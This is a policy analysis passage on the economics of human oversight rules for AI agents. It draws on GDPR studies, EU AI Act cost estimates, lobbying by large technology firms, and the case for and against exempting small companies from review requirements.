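*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR had caused about a third of them to disappear. Arrivals of new apps fell by 47%.

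Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that the study had no control group. Apple's app store had no similar drop, although the GDPR applied to its apps too. Google had also begun to remove outdated apps on a large scale, and the number of apps in its store started falling about two months before the law took effect. These are strong objections to the figure of one third, but they don't show that the GDPR had no effect. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

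New firms also depend on investors. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found that after the regulation took effect in 2018, young European technology firms received fewer and smaller investments relative to firms elsewhere. The effect was especially large for newer firms and those that relied on data.

A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), used a stricter comparison. It compared European industries that rely heavily on personal data with those that don't, then subtracted the same difference in the United States. This removes the effect of a general slump in Europe or in data-heavy industries. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries, relative to the others. But if some investors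 moved their money from European to American data firms, the comparison would count each move twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in America.

The investment studies are the best evidence that a costly rule can hurt new firms. But the GDPR also restricted how companies could use data, and many of them depended on that use for income. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. An oversight rule adds costs but doesn't take away a firm's product, so its effect on new firms may be smaller, unless customers were paying mainly for the agent's speed, which oversight can reduce.

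### What human oversight might cost

Good estimates of oversight costs for AI are scarce, because the EU AI Act's oversight duties don't apply yet. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that an organisation using a high-risk system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. At €30 an hour, €8,000 pays for about 267 hours. The hiring agent in the earlier example rejects 48,000 applicants a year, so its overseer would have about 20 seconds to review each rejection. So the estimate is realistic only for a smaller system or for checks on a sample.

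ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) gives a much higher figure, citing Commission assessments that put compliance for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. Much of the gap probably comes from what each figure includes. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system (a set of documented procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That is a large fixed cost for a small provider, but little of it pays for a person to check what an agent does.

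Some claims about the savings from looser rules are also misleading. The German AI Association (2026) cites projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as evidence of the AI Act's heavy burden, but that figure covers a wider package that also changes data and cybersecurity rules. In its proposal for the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the part that amends the AI Act, the Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. It did agree that the burden falls disproportionately on smaller companies.

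### When a minimum helps the smaller firm

A common minimum standard of oversight can also protect a careful new firm from a large, careless one that undercuts its prices. If both must pay for reviewers, the new firm can compete on its software or service. But the new firm loses overall if the rule's fixed costs exceed what it gains from fairer competition.

Small firms could share those fixed costs. If twenty firms with $5 million in revenue each used one review service with fixed costs of $500,000, each would pay $25,000, or 0.5% of its revenue, plus a fee per case. A post on Futurium, an EU discussion site, proposes something similar for compliance software, so that small firms get tools that large platforms have built for themselves.

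A shared service creates a new risk, because firms may choose whichever service approves cases fastest and cheapest. Regulators would have to test the service by planting errors in its work, as they would in a firm's own work. The contract would also have to let the service's reviewers stop a payment. But a regulator could test one service more often than it could test twenty small firms.

### What large AI companies have lobbied for

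Many large companies have opposed oversight mandates, which one would not expect if the mandates mainly protected them. Workday wanted rules to apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in a decision, and Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from an association whose members include Google and Microsoft, supported delaying the EU AI Act's high-risk rules and called for further simplification. Liberties, a civil-liberties group, says that Meta, Amazon, Apple and others spent millions of euros arguing that the Act was too expensive and threatened innovation.

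The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with the lobbying positions of large technology companies. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* concludes that weak rules strengthen Google, Microsoft and Meta. Similar wording in the proposals and the lobbying positions is only suggestive evidence of influence, because groups that speak for smaller companies asked for some of the same changes. But those groups aren't always independent of large companies. ACT represents app developers, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half its funding came from Apple.

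Opposition from large companies doesn't prove that a rule is good for small ones, because a company may oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule would hurt its rivals more. Companies may support one kind of rule and resist another. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that *Time* published the next year. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. A licence for such models would mostly affect companies that could afford one, while the EU's high-risk rules could make OpenAI's models less attractive to thousands of customers. OpenAI may also sincerely believe that the most capable models pose the greatest danger.

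The delay to the EU AI Act shows that lobbying against a mandate can succeed. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that the outcome will encourage industry to seek further cuts to European digital rules.

### Exempting small firms

Lawmakers can exempt small firms from a rule or ease it for them. The US train crew rule lets smaller railroads run some one-person trains after notifying the regulator, while the largest railroads need approval. In 2026 the EU extended several of the AI Act's concessions for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. It reasoned that these companies face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller ones, but had to follow the rules for large companies as soon as they outgrew the smaller category.

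ACT's *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) argues that such a sudden change discourages companies from growing. French data support the general point. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. The EU's change raises the threshold for some AI rules, but a company approaching 750 employees will still have a reason to stop hiring.

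The EU mostly reduced paperwork. Small mid-caps can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and their quality management systems can be proportionate to their size, as long as they are equally rigorous. The amendments did not change Articles 14 and 26, so a small employer still needs a trained overseer with the power to reverse a hiring agent's decisions. This is a sensible way to help small companies, because it lowers a fixed cost without removing the human check. The help is modest, though, as the Commission expected simpler documentation to save a small mid-cap about €2,000 per high-risk system.

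Exempting small companies from oversight itself would be riskier, because a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its agents can do. Suppose a firm with 20 employees uses agents to pay 10 million invoices a year, averaging €2,000 each, and charges €1 per invoice. Its turnover is only €10 million, but its agents move €20 billion. As agents improve, such a firm needs fewer employees, so a headcount limit would exempt more and more of the work.

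Large firms could also use the exemption. A bank could hire the 20-person firm to make its payments without review, much as a large railroad could lease a line to a small one that only needs to notify the agency. Competitors still paying reviewers would then have a reason to hire exempt firms too. The train rule limits this danger by generally not letting trains with certain hazardous materials run on notice alone.

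For AI agents, lawmakers could base exemptions from human review entirely on the stakes. If no firm had to review payments below $500, up to a daily limit, a small bookkeeping service that paid mostly small bills would need few reviewers, while a 20-person firm that moved billions would need many.
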